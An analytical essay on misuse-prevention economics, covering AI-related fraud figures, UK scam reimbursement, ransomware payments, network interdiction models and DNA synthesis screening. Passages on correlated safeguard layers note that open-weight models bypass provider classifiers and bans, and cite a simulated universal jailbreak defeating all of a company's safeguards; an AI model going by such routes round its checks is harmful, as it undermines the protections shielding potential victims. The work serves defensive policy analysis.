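In its 2025 figures, the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. It received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI puts losses from all investment scams at $8.6 billion.

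The FBI acknowledges that the AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages. But if the figures are right, perfect safeguards on every AI model would have prevented at most about 4% of the total, or about a fifth if the true share were five times as large. Payment controls can also act on the rest.

The same is true of warnings to victims. Since 2024 the FBI has contacted more than 8,000 people who were in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam, and it estimates that this prevented over $500 million in losses. That is an average of more than $60,000 per person, although nobody can observe what they would otherwise have lost.

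### Making payment firms share the loss

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in giving payment firms a financial reason to stop scams. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the offender deceives someone into making a bank transfer. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a firm loses money if it lets an offender collect the proceeds through one of its accounts.

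Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers the first year of the rule. The value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. Firms had improved their monitoring and added warnings and specialist staff, and some held risky payments while they checked them. Such delays are useful because stolen money is hard to get back, and sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

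It is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. The rule's incentives may explain this, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to move back towards the average in the next. The interviews are stronger evidence. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary scheme called the rule "the main driver" of its investment in new controls. Frontier Economics also thinks that AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rule, in which case the rule's effect is larger than 21%.

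Some of the fraud may simply have moved. Losses from scams that use international payments, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. How much this matters depends on how much of the increase the rule caused:

| Assumption | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scams, less firms' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million | £17 million to £29 million |
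| Also counting £18 million for scams not yet reported, and blaming the rule for the whole international increase | −£4 million to £8 million |
| The same, but blaming the rule for half of the increase | about £16 million to £28 million |

The first two rows are Frontier Economics' estimates, and the third follows from its figures. None includes the distress that victims avoid or the inconvenience to customers whose legitimate payments firms delay.

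Reimbursement helps victims greatly, but alone it takes nothing from the offender. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, 88% of the money lost to scams that the rule covers. The rule reduces fraud only to the extent that it leads firms to block more payments. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees argued that it puts the burden in the wrong place, since many scams begin on online platforms or by telephone. The PSR accepts that criminals are adapting and wants technology and telecoms companies to do more. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) includes a formal consultation on the policy, planned for December 2026.

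### Ransom payments

Ransomware locks up an organisation's data so that the attacker can demand money to release it. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, found 267 variants in financial institutions' reports of incidents from 2022 to 2024. Defeating one variant therefore blocks only a small part of the technical stage, but every attacker who wants a ransom has to collect it. Reported payments over the three years totalled more than $2.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN analysis shows scope of ransomware problem* (2025).

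PYMNTS's *FinCEN*, a news report on the same analysis, gives the annual figures. Payments fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024. FinCEN attributes the fall to police action against two large groups, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, so the fall is not evidence that payment controls work. The number of incidents barely changed, from 1,512 to 1,476, so the average payment per incident fell from about $730,000 to $500,000. Cutting criminals' income by a third did not produce a similar cut in the harm to victims, at least within a year.

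Governments can also restrict ransom payments. Sanctions can make it illegal to pay a named group, and a bill in the US Congress would block large ransom payments by financial institutions. Both should make the crime less profitable over time, but they would hurt victims who have no other quick way to recover their data. Sanctions also depend on knowing who will receive the money, which is difficult when groups break up and return under new names. FinCEN's totals can't show whether sanctions contributed to the fall in 2024, because the police operations happened at the same time.

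### Harm without a profit motive

These controls work on offenders who want repeated income. Investigators could find a spam shop's bank because the shop had to sell to strangers, and freezing its revenue hurt the shop. A person who wants to cause damage for its own sake has no sales or revenue, and leaves a financial trace only by spending money.

Large or unusual spending can expose someone, but a bank learns very little from small purchases. McCoy and colleagues explain that when approving a card payment, the buyer's bank can consider details such as the shop's country, its type of business and the amount. For dangerous materials, a check by the supplier is usually much better informed, because the supplier sees exactly what the customer is ordering.

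The rarity of catastrophic plans makes the problem worse. Before the UK rule, scams accounted for about £181 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments. If a control stopped 80% of scam payments by value and delayed 0.1% of honest ones, it would stop about £145 of scams and delay about £1,000 of honest payments out of each £1 million. Most customers would probably accept that if the delays were short. But if one purchase in 100 million were part of a plan to cause a catastrophe, a control with the same accuracy would flag about 125,000 innocent purchases for each dangerous one it caught, too many to investigate. To help stop such plans, a bank needs a more specific lead, such as a suspect's name or a report from a supplier.

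Payment controls can still affect people with no financial motive if those people buy what they need from someone who has one. For example, some websites will flood a target with internet traffic for a few dollars, and their customers may not intend to profit from it. In 2014 PayPal began suspending the accounts these sites used to collect fees. The accounts then lasted less than half as long as before, and several sites closed. Most of the others switched to different payment methods, apparently with fewer customers. PayPal could disrupt the sites because they needed a steady stream of paying customers. It could not have disrupted an attacker who already had the tools, or who could get them from an open-weight model running on their own computer.

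## What happens when the adversary adapts

Most of the online pharmacies that lost an account after a complaint opened another at a different bank. Interdiction models already allow for this adaptation, because the adversary sees the defender's plan before choosing a route. Whether the plan still protects in practice depends on what the model leaves out.

### What the worst-case value guarantees

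Suppose the defender wants to keep the adversary's chance of success low. Let P(r, x) be the chance of success on route r under plan x, and let x* be the best plan the defender can afford. The model's answer, v*, is the largest value of P(r, x*) over all routes, so

P(r, x*) ≤ v* for every route r in the network

An adversary who knows the whole plan and chooses perfectly reaches v*. One who is badly informed or chooses carelessly does no better and often does worse. In the earlier worked example, when there was no unscreened supplier, the two safeguards together held the adversary's chance to 0.06 whichever source of assistance the adversary chose.

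The guarantee holds only if the network contains every route, the adversary has the goal the model assumes, and the safeguards work as well as their ratings. If the network omits a route that succeeds with probability u, the adversary's true chance of success is the larger of v* and u. In the example, a defender who left out the unscreened supplier would expect a chance of 0.06 when the true chance was 0.12.

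Missing routes matter more as protection on the known routes improves. A missing route with a 10% success rate makes no difference while the best of the known routes succeeds 20% of the time. Once safeguards have cut the success rate of the known routes to 6%, the missing route determines the risk, and more spending on the known ones doesn't reduce it.

The guarantee also covers only the quantity the defender chose to measure. A plan that limits the number of fraudulent payments doesn't limit the amount stolen, and a plan to prevent one kind of harm doesn't stop an adversary who is willing to cause another kind instead.

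Errors in the ratings matter most on arcs without substitutes. The safeguard on the hosted model could be much weaker than its rating without changing the result, because the adversary would use the open-weight model anyway. When every route passes through screening, however, an error in its rating changes the result. If screening's true pass probability is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the adversary's chance of success rises from 0.08 to 0.12.

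### When the defender has only part of the map

One response to missing information is to draw many possible networks and look for a plan that works tolerably in all of them. Gupta and colleagues did this for cocaine trafficking. They had a reasonable basis for the places in their starting network but little evidence for the links. They generated 2,560 versions by varying how many long-distance links survived, how densely neighbouring places were connected, and how traffic was distributed. For each version, they calculated link capacities that fitted estimates of the cocaine passing through 22 regions.

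They kept the 230 versions that differed from those regional estimates by no more than 50% on average. This is a loose standard of agreement with the data, and the real network may not resemble any of the 230. They then solved

minimise over x: [the largest value, over all versions, of the maximum flow that remains]

Blocking the first few places reduced the flow steeply, and blocking more reduced it less. But the best places to block varied widely between versions, especially when the defender could block only a few. A single robust plan, chosen for all 230 versions together, was near-optimal at low budgets, but at higher budgets it did worse than plans designed for individual versions. A core group of places came up repeatedly across versions and budgets, and those are probably the safest places to start.

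The best choices differ most at low budgets, yet the robust plan also does best there. One explanation is that several starting points are about equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The test of "near-optimal" was also fairly lenient. The robust plan's result fell within the range of results from the tailored plans, but it may not have been close to the best result in every version.

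Planning for the worst version can also be too cautious. The worked example has two possible maps, one with an unscreened supplier and one without. The table gives the adversary's chance of success under each safeguard. Regret is how much worse a choice is than the best choice for the map that turns out to be correct.

| Safeguard | No unscreened supplier | Unscreened supplier exists | Worst case | Largest regret |
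|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Screening at acquisition | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

A defender who looks only at the worst case protects the hosted model, because the worst-case risk is then 0.15, compared with 0.16 for screening. Compared with screening, this choice lowers risk by 0.01 if an unscreened supplier exists but raises it by 0.07 if none does. Screening therefore gives the lower average risk unless the chance that such a supplier exists is above 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of robustness are possible, and for AI misuse the choice of definition could easily change the recommendation.

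Each side also moves only once in their model. The traffickers reroute their cocaine around the blocked places but don't open new links, and the defender doesn't learn from what happens. Gupta and colleagues leave repeated play to future work.

### When both sides play again

Ketkov and Prokopyev study a multi-round game in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*. The adversary knows the whole network, while the defender starts out knowing only part of it. In each round, the defender blocks a limited number of the arcs it knows, the adversary takes a route, and the defender adds that route to its map of the network.

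Earlier research had found that a defender who always blocks the most damaging set of known arcs eventually finds the best plan for the full network, provided the adversary always takes the shortest open route. Ketkov and Prokopyev asked what happens when the adversary plans ahead instead.

Planning ahead helped the adversary most when the defender had more resources. In one set of random networks with ten rounds, it lowered the adversary's total cost in about 1% of cases when the defender could block one arc per round. When the defender could block ten, it lowered the cost in about 42% of cases and raised it in 18%. A well-funded defender therefore has more reason to expect an adversary that plans ahead and to stop simply reacting to the previous round.

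In the model, monitoring is also valuable when it fails to stop a fraud, because the provider learns which route the attacker used and can use that knowledge in the next round. This works for crimes that happen every day, but a defender against a rare catastrophe may never see a completed attempt and so has to learn from failed attempts, near misses and exercises.

### Randomised defence

A defender can also choose safeguards at random, so that the adversary knows the odds but not the outcome. Suppose there are two routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and the defender can close only one. If the adversary can see which is closed, the chance remains 20%. If the defender picks which one to close by tossing a coin, and the adversary has to commit to a route before finding out the result, the chance falls to 10%, even though the defender still closes only one route.

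Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, work out how large this advantage can be. Their defender can remove Γ arcs in a maximum-flow problem and assigns a probability to each possible set of Γ arcs. The adversary plans a flow knowing only those probabilities. They prove that

flow under the best fixed plan ÷ average flow under the best randomised plan ≤ Γ + 1

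One of the paper's examples comes close to this limit. Suppose goods pass through 100 narrow arcs of capacity 1, then through five wide arcs of unlimited capacity, and the defender can remove four arcs. Removing four wide arcs achieves nothing if the adversary can see which one is left, because that arc can carry everything. The best fixed plan is to remove four narrow arcs, which leaves a flow of 96. A randomising defender instead leaves one wide arc open, chosen uniformly at random. However the adversary divides the goods, only 20 units get through on average. The flow under the best fixed plan is 4.8 times as large, just below the limit of 5.

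Bertsimas and colleagues also prove that a defender who randomises which arcs to remove, and keeps the draw secret, does as well on average as one who sees the adversary's planned flow before choosing.

That secrecy has to last until the adversary commits. In the two-route example, an adversary who can try one route, fail without consequences, and try the other before the next coin toss is back to a 20% chance. A chatbot user learns immediately that the model has refused, so randomizing refusals would help little. Randomness should help more with unannounced audits and spot checks, because someone planning an offence can't find out in advance whether a check will happen.

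Randomising may help even when the adversary sees the outcome. *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction* (Sadana and Delage, 2020) models a defender who blocks arcs in a network, is unsure of their capacities and wants to avoid the worst outcomes. The adversary observes both the capacities and the blocked arcs, so the benefit of randomising comes from hedging rather than secrecy. A fixed plan was often best. Where randomising helped, it improved the defender's objective by 4% on average, and by as much as 19% on average in tests on new data.

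### How drug suppliers adapted

Real adversaries can also open new routes, which none of these models allows. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates this process in a model called NarcoLogic. Two trafficking organisations decide which places in Central America to use, and local groups decide where to send each shipment. Each month, an enforcement agency chooses which links to police. A trafficking organisation expands to new places when it loses more to seizures than it will tolerate, and concentrates on fewer when losses are low.

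The simulated traffic moved south over time, as the real traffic had. In seven of the eight areas compared, its volume was broadly consistent with US government records. With more capacity, the agency seized more cocaine, so it would have thought it was succeeding if it judged itself by volume. But the number of places where traffickers were active didn't fall, and the total value seized was no higher than at the baseline capacity. Cocaine is worth less near the start of its journey, so traffickers can lose more of it there without losing more money.

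Magliocca and colleagues conclude from a simulation that interdiction spreads trafficking into new areas. The area traffickers actually used between South America and the United States grew from 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017. But the simulation can't prove that interdiction caused this growth, because it assumes that losses make traffickers expand, and some of the records used to test it were also used to set its parameters.

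The version of the simulation without a central organisation that could see losses across the whole network badly underestimated shipments or predicted them too late in nearly every area, because local groups never moved to remote places. Adapting on this scale seems to take an organisation that can see the whole network and afford longer routes, and a lone adversary may be able to do neither.

A safeguard can still be useful when it displaces the adversary to another route. In the shortest-path version, it succeeds if the new route is longer than the old one. Supporters of drug interdiction, for example, argue that it keeps prices higher than they would be in a legal market. A safeguard's value depends on how much longer the new route is and how soon the adversary finds it.

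*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured this for methamphetamine. In mid-1995 the US government cut off a major source of the chemicals that producers needed. The price tripled, and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen months.

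For a while, then, the chemicals were a chokepoint, and controlling them prevented a great deal of harm. Users did not appear to switch to other drugs, since admissions for heroin and cocaine did not rise. But suppliers found a replacement within about a year and a half. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, so success against one harm didn't extend to others.

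Other controls lasted longer. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug-making chemicals. They judged 23 ineffective and 14 effective, with effects lasting from months to several years. Some of the ineffective controls covered chemicals that producers weren't using, or affected only small producers. In network terms, these are safeguards on arcs outside the adversary's best route. In other cases, suppliers found new sources or routes.

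One study in the review estimated that US state laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine domestically by between 114% and 190%. Imports from Mexico then cut the effect on prices by 62% to 83%. The laws made one arc much longer, but buyers avoided most of the added cost because another arc was available.

The most durable success was a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine. The number of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%, and studies covering five to eight years found that the improvements reversed little or not at all. The chemical was a direct substitute for another that the government had controlled since 1989, and its production and exports had surged shortly before the rule. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that controlling the substitute may explain the strong effect. A defender who blocks one option and sees where suppliers go next can sometimes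 achieve far more with the second safeguard than with the first.

This evidence is limited because nearly all the studies compare trends before and after a rule, and seven of them had a high risk that some other event influenced the result.

Controls can also change who the adversary is. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) examines Czech controls in a market of mostly small producers. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not change overall, but organised groups became more involved. If a safeguard removes amateurs and their customers turn to professionals, the average adversary becomes more capable even if the number of offences stays the same.

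### When crime did not move

Drug dealers have customers, income and a strong reason to find another way. Evidence on ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It looked for displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the area or type of crime the measure covers. The table gives the results as reported in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

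| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of examinations that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the crime reduction, so the measures were still worthwhile.

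The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that offenders prefer familiar places, targets and methods, and many find that learning new ones isn't worth the effort. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud without a visible increase in other crimes. Career criminals and people who offend for money or to support an addiction are more likely to switch than opportunists, who are more likely to stop.

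These averages may be too optimistic for AI misuse. Nearly half of the examinations were about moves to another place, whereas someone who misuses AI is more likely to change method or target. Researchers can also miss displacement if offenders move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that is harder to detect, and the Center gives internet fraud as an example. The effort of learning an unfamiliar method is also one of the main reasons offenders stay with what they know, and AI may reduce that effort.

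Hidden car trackers seem to have displaced almost no crime. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that rates of other crimes did not change appreciably when LoJack reduced car theft. A thief who sees a lock has a reason to choose another car. Hidden transmitters are randomised defence in practice, since the thief has to commit before learning whether a car has one, which makes every car riskier to steal. The owners who paid for the device received less than 10% of its total benefit.

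Uncertainty may deter online buyers and sellers too. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated how an online drug market would respond to disruption, using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing the most important participants worked well if the authorities could do it on a large scale. If they could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more buyers and transactions by removing many weakly connected users or by flooding the market with misleading signals.

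The share of adversaries who switch can decide which safeguard is better. In the worked example without an unscreened supplier, the safeguard on the hosted model leaves a 2% chance of success for an adversary who stays with that model and 15% for one who switches. If a share d of adversaries switch, the average is

0.02 × (1 − d) + 0.15 × d

Screening leaves 8% in either case, so the hosted-model safeguard is better only if fewer than about 46% of adversaries switch. In an interdiction model, everyone switches. For common frauds, where many offenders are opportunists, that assumption could lead a defender to undervalue safeguards on the most popular route. The assumption is much more accurate for a catastrophe that only a few determined people would attempt.

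### Cheaper and more frequent attempts

An adversary can try the same route more often instead of switching to another, which becomes easier if AI makes each attempt cheaper. Suppose each cyberattack on an organisation has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. Ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 63%. If better security lowers the chance per attempt to 0.05%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts falls to about 5%. Cheaper attacks therefore make basic security more valuable, although they also make each remaining weakness more dangerous.

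### Layers that fail together

Defenders often respond to adaptation by adding layers, in the hope that an adversary who gets past one will be stopped by the next. If three layers each let through 10% of attempts and are independent, only 0.1% of attempts pass all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The calculation is wrong if one cause can defeat several layers at once. Two filters trained on the same examples, for instance, are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model bypasses the provider's classifiers, identity checks and account bans together, so counting them as three separate obstacles would greatly exaggerate the protection.

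Suppose a common cause defeats every layer with probability c. When it is absent, the layers work independently, and each lets an attempt through with probability q. The chance of passing n layers is then

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

The table keeps each layer's overall pass rate at 10%, so tests of single layers would give the same result in every column.

| Number of layers | Independent | Common cause in 1% of attempts | Common cause in 5% of attempts |
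|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With a 5% common cause, three layers let through about 50 times as many attempts as multiplying their pass rates predicts, and a fourth layer adds almost nothing. A defender who knows each layer's pass rate but not how the layers depend on each other can guarantee only the protection of the strongest single layer. Here that means a 10% pass rate, because the same tenth of attempts might get through every layer.

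Adaptation makes the problem worse because a patient adversary looks for the common cause, which a careless one would find only by chance. Exploiting it defeats all the layers with the effort of defeating one, as the universal jailbreak does in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. A value of c estimated from ordinary users would then be too low for the adversaries who matter most.

Layers can also strengthen each other. If a failed attempt at one layer alerts the people running the next, an adversary who tries again has a smaller chance of getting through than the separate pass rates suggest. This requires organisations that may have little contact, such as an AI company and a DNA supplier, to share information.

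Testing layers of safeguards together is safer than multiplying the results of separate tests. Clymer and colleagues do this within one company by measuring how long testers take to get past all its safeguards together. No comparable test is likely to cover a model, a supplier and a bank at once, so analysts have to judge how likely those safeguards are to fail together. Safeguards at different stages probably share fewer technical weaknesses than several filters on one model, but a skilled and well-funded adversary may still be good at getting past all of them.

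The choice of what to improve also changes. In the table's 5% column, adding a fourth layer to three lowers the adversary's chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points. Halving the probability of the common cause instead would lower it from 5% to about 2.5%.

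## What the models assume about limited defensive budgets

Whether to add a fourth layer or work on the common cause also depends on what each would cost. Interdiction models handle cost in a single line, the budget limit Σ bₖxₖ ≤ B, which contains four assumptions:

1. One defender chooses all the safeguards.
2. That defender has one budget, in one unit, usually money.
3. The defender knows what each safeguard costs, and the cost stays the same whatever else happens.
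4. Money can move freely from any arc to any other.

None of these models fits the path from an AI capability to harm very well. AI companies pay for refusal training and classifiers, DNA suppliers for screening, and banks for fraud monitoring. Governments pay for the police and for NIST's work on screening standards. Nobody sets a total budget for all these defenders, and one defender's work can depend on another's budget. NTI points out that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", so the quality of suppliers' screening will depend partly on what Congress gives NIST.

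Money is also a poor common unit for defensive resources, because it can't quickly buy some of what defenders lack. The volunteers who repaired software during Project Glasswing ran short of time. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security. Modelers can set a separate limit for each resource, but the scarcest one may then determine the plan, however much money is left.

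As for the assumption that costs are known, Gupta and colleagues had no cost data for their trafficking network and expect costs to vary with infrastructure, geography and enforcement resources. Costs also change over time. *Safety by design* notes that DNA has become cheaper to make but not to screen, so suppliers that screen spend a growing share of their income on it.

The costs of separate safeguards don't simply add up, either. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) estimates that $50,000 of shared hardware could compare all the world's DNA orders with a database of hazards for five years. Once the system exists, the computing cost of adding another supplier is close to zero. (The estimate leaves out the staff who examine flagged orders, who cost far more.)

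Money does sometimes move between defenders. Foundations pay for free screening tools, and *Safety by design* includes compensating companies that screen among its policy options. But a bank has no reason to spend its fraud budget on a DNA supplier's database, even if that would prevent more harm. Governments can overcome this by requiring others to spend. RAND Europe, whose cost-benefit study of DNA screening appears below, expects a mandatory EU rule to cost public authorities about €18 million a year and suppliers about €270 million. A government with the power to regulate is therefore limited by politics as much as by money.

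### The best purchase depends on the total budget

Even a single defender with known costs can choose badly by buying safeguards one at a time. In this abstract maximum-flow example, all flow must pass through two stages, and every arc in the first connects to every arc in the second. Stage one has arcs a and b, with a capacity of 5 each. Stage two has arcs c, d and e, with capacities of 6, 2 and 2. Each stage can carry 10, so the maximum flow is 10. Removing any arc uses one unit of the budget.

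| Budget | Best plan | Flow left | Best single removal each time | Flow left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 4 | c | 4 |
| 2 | a and b | 0 | c and d | 2 |
| 3 | a and b, with one unit unspent | 0 | c, d and e | 0 |

With one unit, the defender should remove c, because the rest of stage two can carry only 4, while removing a or b would leave a flow of 5. With two units, the defender should close stage one completely and leave c in place. The best single safeguard is therefore not part of the best pair, and a defender who has already removed c needs three units in total to stop the flow, instead of two.

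A defender who expects more money later may do better to start with the weaker purchase. Suppose the defender has one unit this year, will receive another next year with probability π, and can't undo a removal. The expected flow over the two years is

c first: 4 + 2π + 4(1 − π) = 8 − 2π

a first: 5 + 0π + 5(1 − π) = 10 − 5π

Starting with *a* is better if π is above two-thirds. A reliable budget is therefore more valuable than an unreliable one of the same size, because it lets the defender begin a plan that helps only when complete. Funding that a legislature renews each year pushes defenders to buy things that help immediately.

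### When each stage has its own budget

If a different defender pays for each stage, the single limit becomes one limit per defender:

Σ bₖxₖ ≤ Bᵢ, summed over the arcs that defender i controls

Any plan that fits within the separate limits also fits within a pooled budget of the same total, so separating the budgets cannot improve the best result, but it can make it much worse. In the example, suppose one defender controls stage one, another controls stage two, and each has one unit. The first can remove a or b, and the second removes c. The remaining flow is 4, compared with 0 if they pooled their two units. The first defender's unit achieves nothing, since the flow would be 4 without it.

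Each defender may have spent its money sensibly from its own point of view. The second would have to give up its only safeguard and pay for one at the other stage, which a company would rarely do without a contract or a legal duty. Sharing plans would help somewhat, because the first defender could at least avoid spending its unit.

### Defenders who depend on each other

The defenders discussed so far have separate budgets but the same aim. Economists have also studied what happens when each defender looks after its own interests. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airline baggage as its main example. An airline can screen the bags it accepts, but a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen.

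In their two-airline model, screening costs c and removes the risk from an airline's own bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a probability p of suffering a loss L from those bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a probability q of the same loss from a transferred bag. The loss can happen only once. With invented values of c = 32, p = 0.4, q = 0.3 and L = 100, an airline's expected costs are:

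| This airline | Other airline screens | Other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 32 | 62 |
| Does not screen | 40 | 58 |

Each airline prefers to screen if the other does (32 against 40) and prefers not to if the other doesn't (62 against 58). They could therefore end up not screening, at 58 each, although they would be better off if both screened. This happens whenever c lies between p(1 − q)L and pL, and making one airline screen is then enough to persuade the other.

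DNA suppliers share a risk of this kind. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports an industry fear that a near miss blamed on gene synthesis could damage every company. But persuading a few suppliers may not persuade the rest. IFP says suppliers see almost no private benefit from screening, partly because investigators can rarely trace misused DNA to its maker without good records. In the model, that makes pL smaller than c, so a supplier won't screen regardless of what its competitors do. Better records would raise pL, but without them a mandate has to reach the reluctant suppliers directly.

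The effect of each defender's spending also depends on how the separate efforts combine. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) compares three cases, in which protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot). If each resident of an island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch decides whether the island floods. If several residents try to shoot down one incoming missile, a single good shot is enough. Hirshleifer found that people acting separately generally provide too little protection, but the shortfall tends to be smaller in the weakest-link case and larger in the best-shot case.

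Varian (2004) applied the same three cases to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Suppose three companies face the same costs but would choose different levels of protection, 2, 5 and 9, if each had to provide all of it alone. When efforts add up, the company that wants 9 provides all the protection and the others provide none. In the weakest-link case, protection can't rise above 2, so the other two companies have no reason to provide more than that. Adding companies tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, since a new company may want even less protection.

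The path from AI capability to harm combines two of these cases. Interchangeable suppliers or AI models are a weakest-link case, because a well-informed adversary will choose the least protected one. A careful company might therefore gain by paying for safety tools at a careless company in the same stage. Delays at successive stages add up, so companies at different stages may free ride, with an AI company relying on DNA suppliers to stop an adversary while the suppliers rely on the AI company. These are inferences from very simple models, and real companies also act because of laws, reputation and the convictions of their staff.

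### Attackers who choose among targets

Spreading a budget evenly is rarely the best response to a strategic attacker. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, considers a defender who protects several sites from an attacker who sees the defences and strikes where the expected gain is largest. To make that gain as small as possible, the defender should start with the most attractive site and protect it until another becomes equally attractive.

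Suppose two targets are worth 100 and 60 to the attacker, an attack on an undefended target always succeeds, and each unit of spending on a target lowers the chance of success there by 5 percentage points. The first 8 units should all go to the larger target, which reduces the attacker's expected gain there to 60. After that, the defender should divide spending so that the expected gains from the two targets stay equal. With 10 units, the best division is 8.75 and 1.25, and the attacker can expect 56.25 from either target. With an even split, the attacker could expect 75 from the larger target.

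In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) add uncertainty about which targets the attacker prefers. Protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely, so the defender's best choice is sometimes to leave a location undefended. One central defender does better than several separate ones, because each of those ignores the attacks it pushes onto the rest and may compete to be slightly less attractive than its neighbours. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, by contrast, one airline's screening protects the other, so airlines may screen too little. Fraud controls at banks probably have both effects. Closing a criminal's account protects other banks' customers, while a visible control may send the criminal to another bank.

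Bier and colleagues also find that the defender prefers the attacker to know how the resources are spread, because visible protection steers the attacker towards targets where an attack does less damage. This need not contradict the case for secrecy about which DNA suppliers screen. If every supplier that doesn't screen offers the same dangerous material, publicity can't steer the adversary towards a less damaging one.

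### How much each unit of spending covers

Interdiction models usually include only one kind of harm, so they leave out how safeguards differ in scope. A safeguard on an AI model can cover many kinds of harm, but only when the adversary gets help from that model. Downstream safeguards usually cover a single kind of harm and apply to adversaries who get help from many sources. The table gives invented figures for expected yearly harm, broken down by where the adversary gets help.

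| Harm | One company's model | Other AI models | No AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 6 | 14 | 60 | 80 |
| Cyber attacks | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Biological attacks | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 46 | 90 | 160 |

A safeguard that halves all harm from the one company's model removes 12 units, while a downstream safeguard that halves biological attacks from every source removes 15. The model-level safeguard therefore removes more harm per dollar only if it costs less than 80% as much. If half of the harm it stops reappears through other models, it removes only 6 units and has to cost less than 40% as much. A standard that halved harm from all AI models would remove 35 units, and payment controls that halved fraud would remove 40. Downstream safeguards also displace harm, which would lower their figures.

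Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for securing later stages partly because some developers will probably release models without safeguards. Such releases would move harm from the table's first column to its second, where the first company's spending can't affect it.

Some model-level safeguards are narrow. Filtering biology out of one model's training data covers one harm from one source, while account bans can cover every harm the provider can recognise. Some downstream measures also protect against harms other than misuse. Powell's paper includes threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and a defender who counts only deliberate attacks will undervalue measures that also work against natural threats.

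### What DNA screening costs and returns

Economists have estimated both the costs and the benefits of DNA screening, unlike those of most safeguards. Advocates most often quote the estimate that the UK would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. It comes from *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK* (2025), by Fady, Heron and colleagues for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Hovde and colleagues, the study follows the government's standard method and covers orders longer than 50 base pairs (the units of DNA length). IFP gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. Together, the two figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million, mostly from a lower chance of a pandemic.

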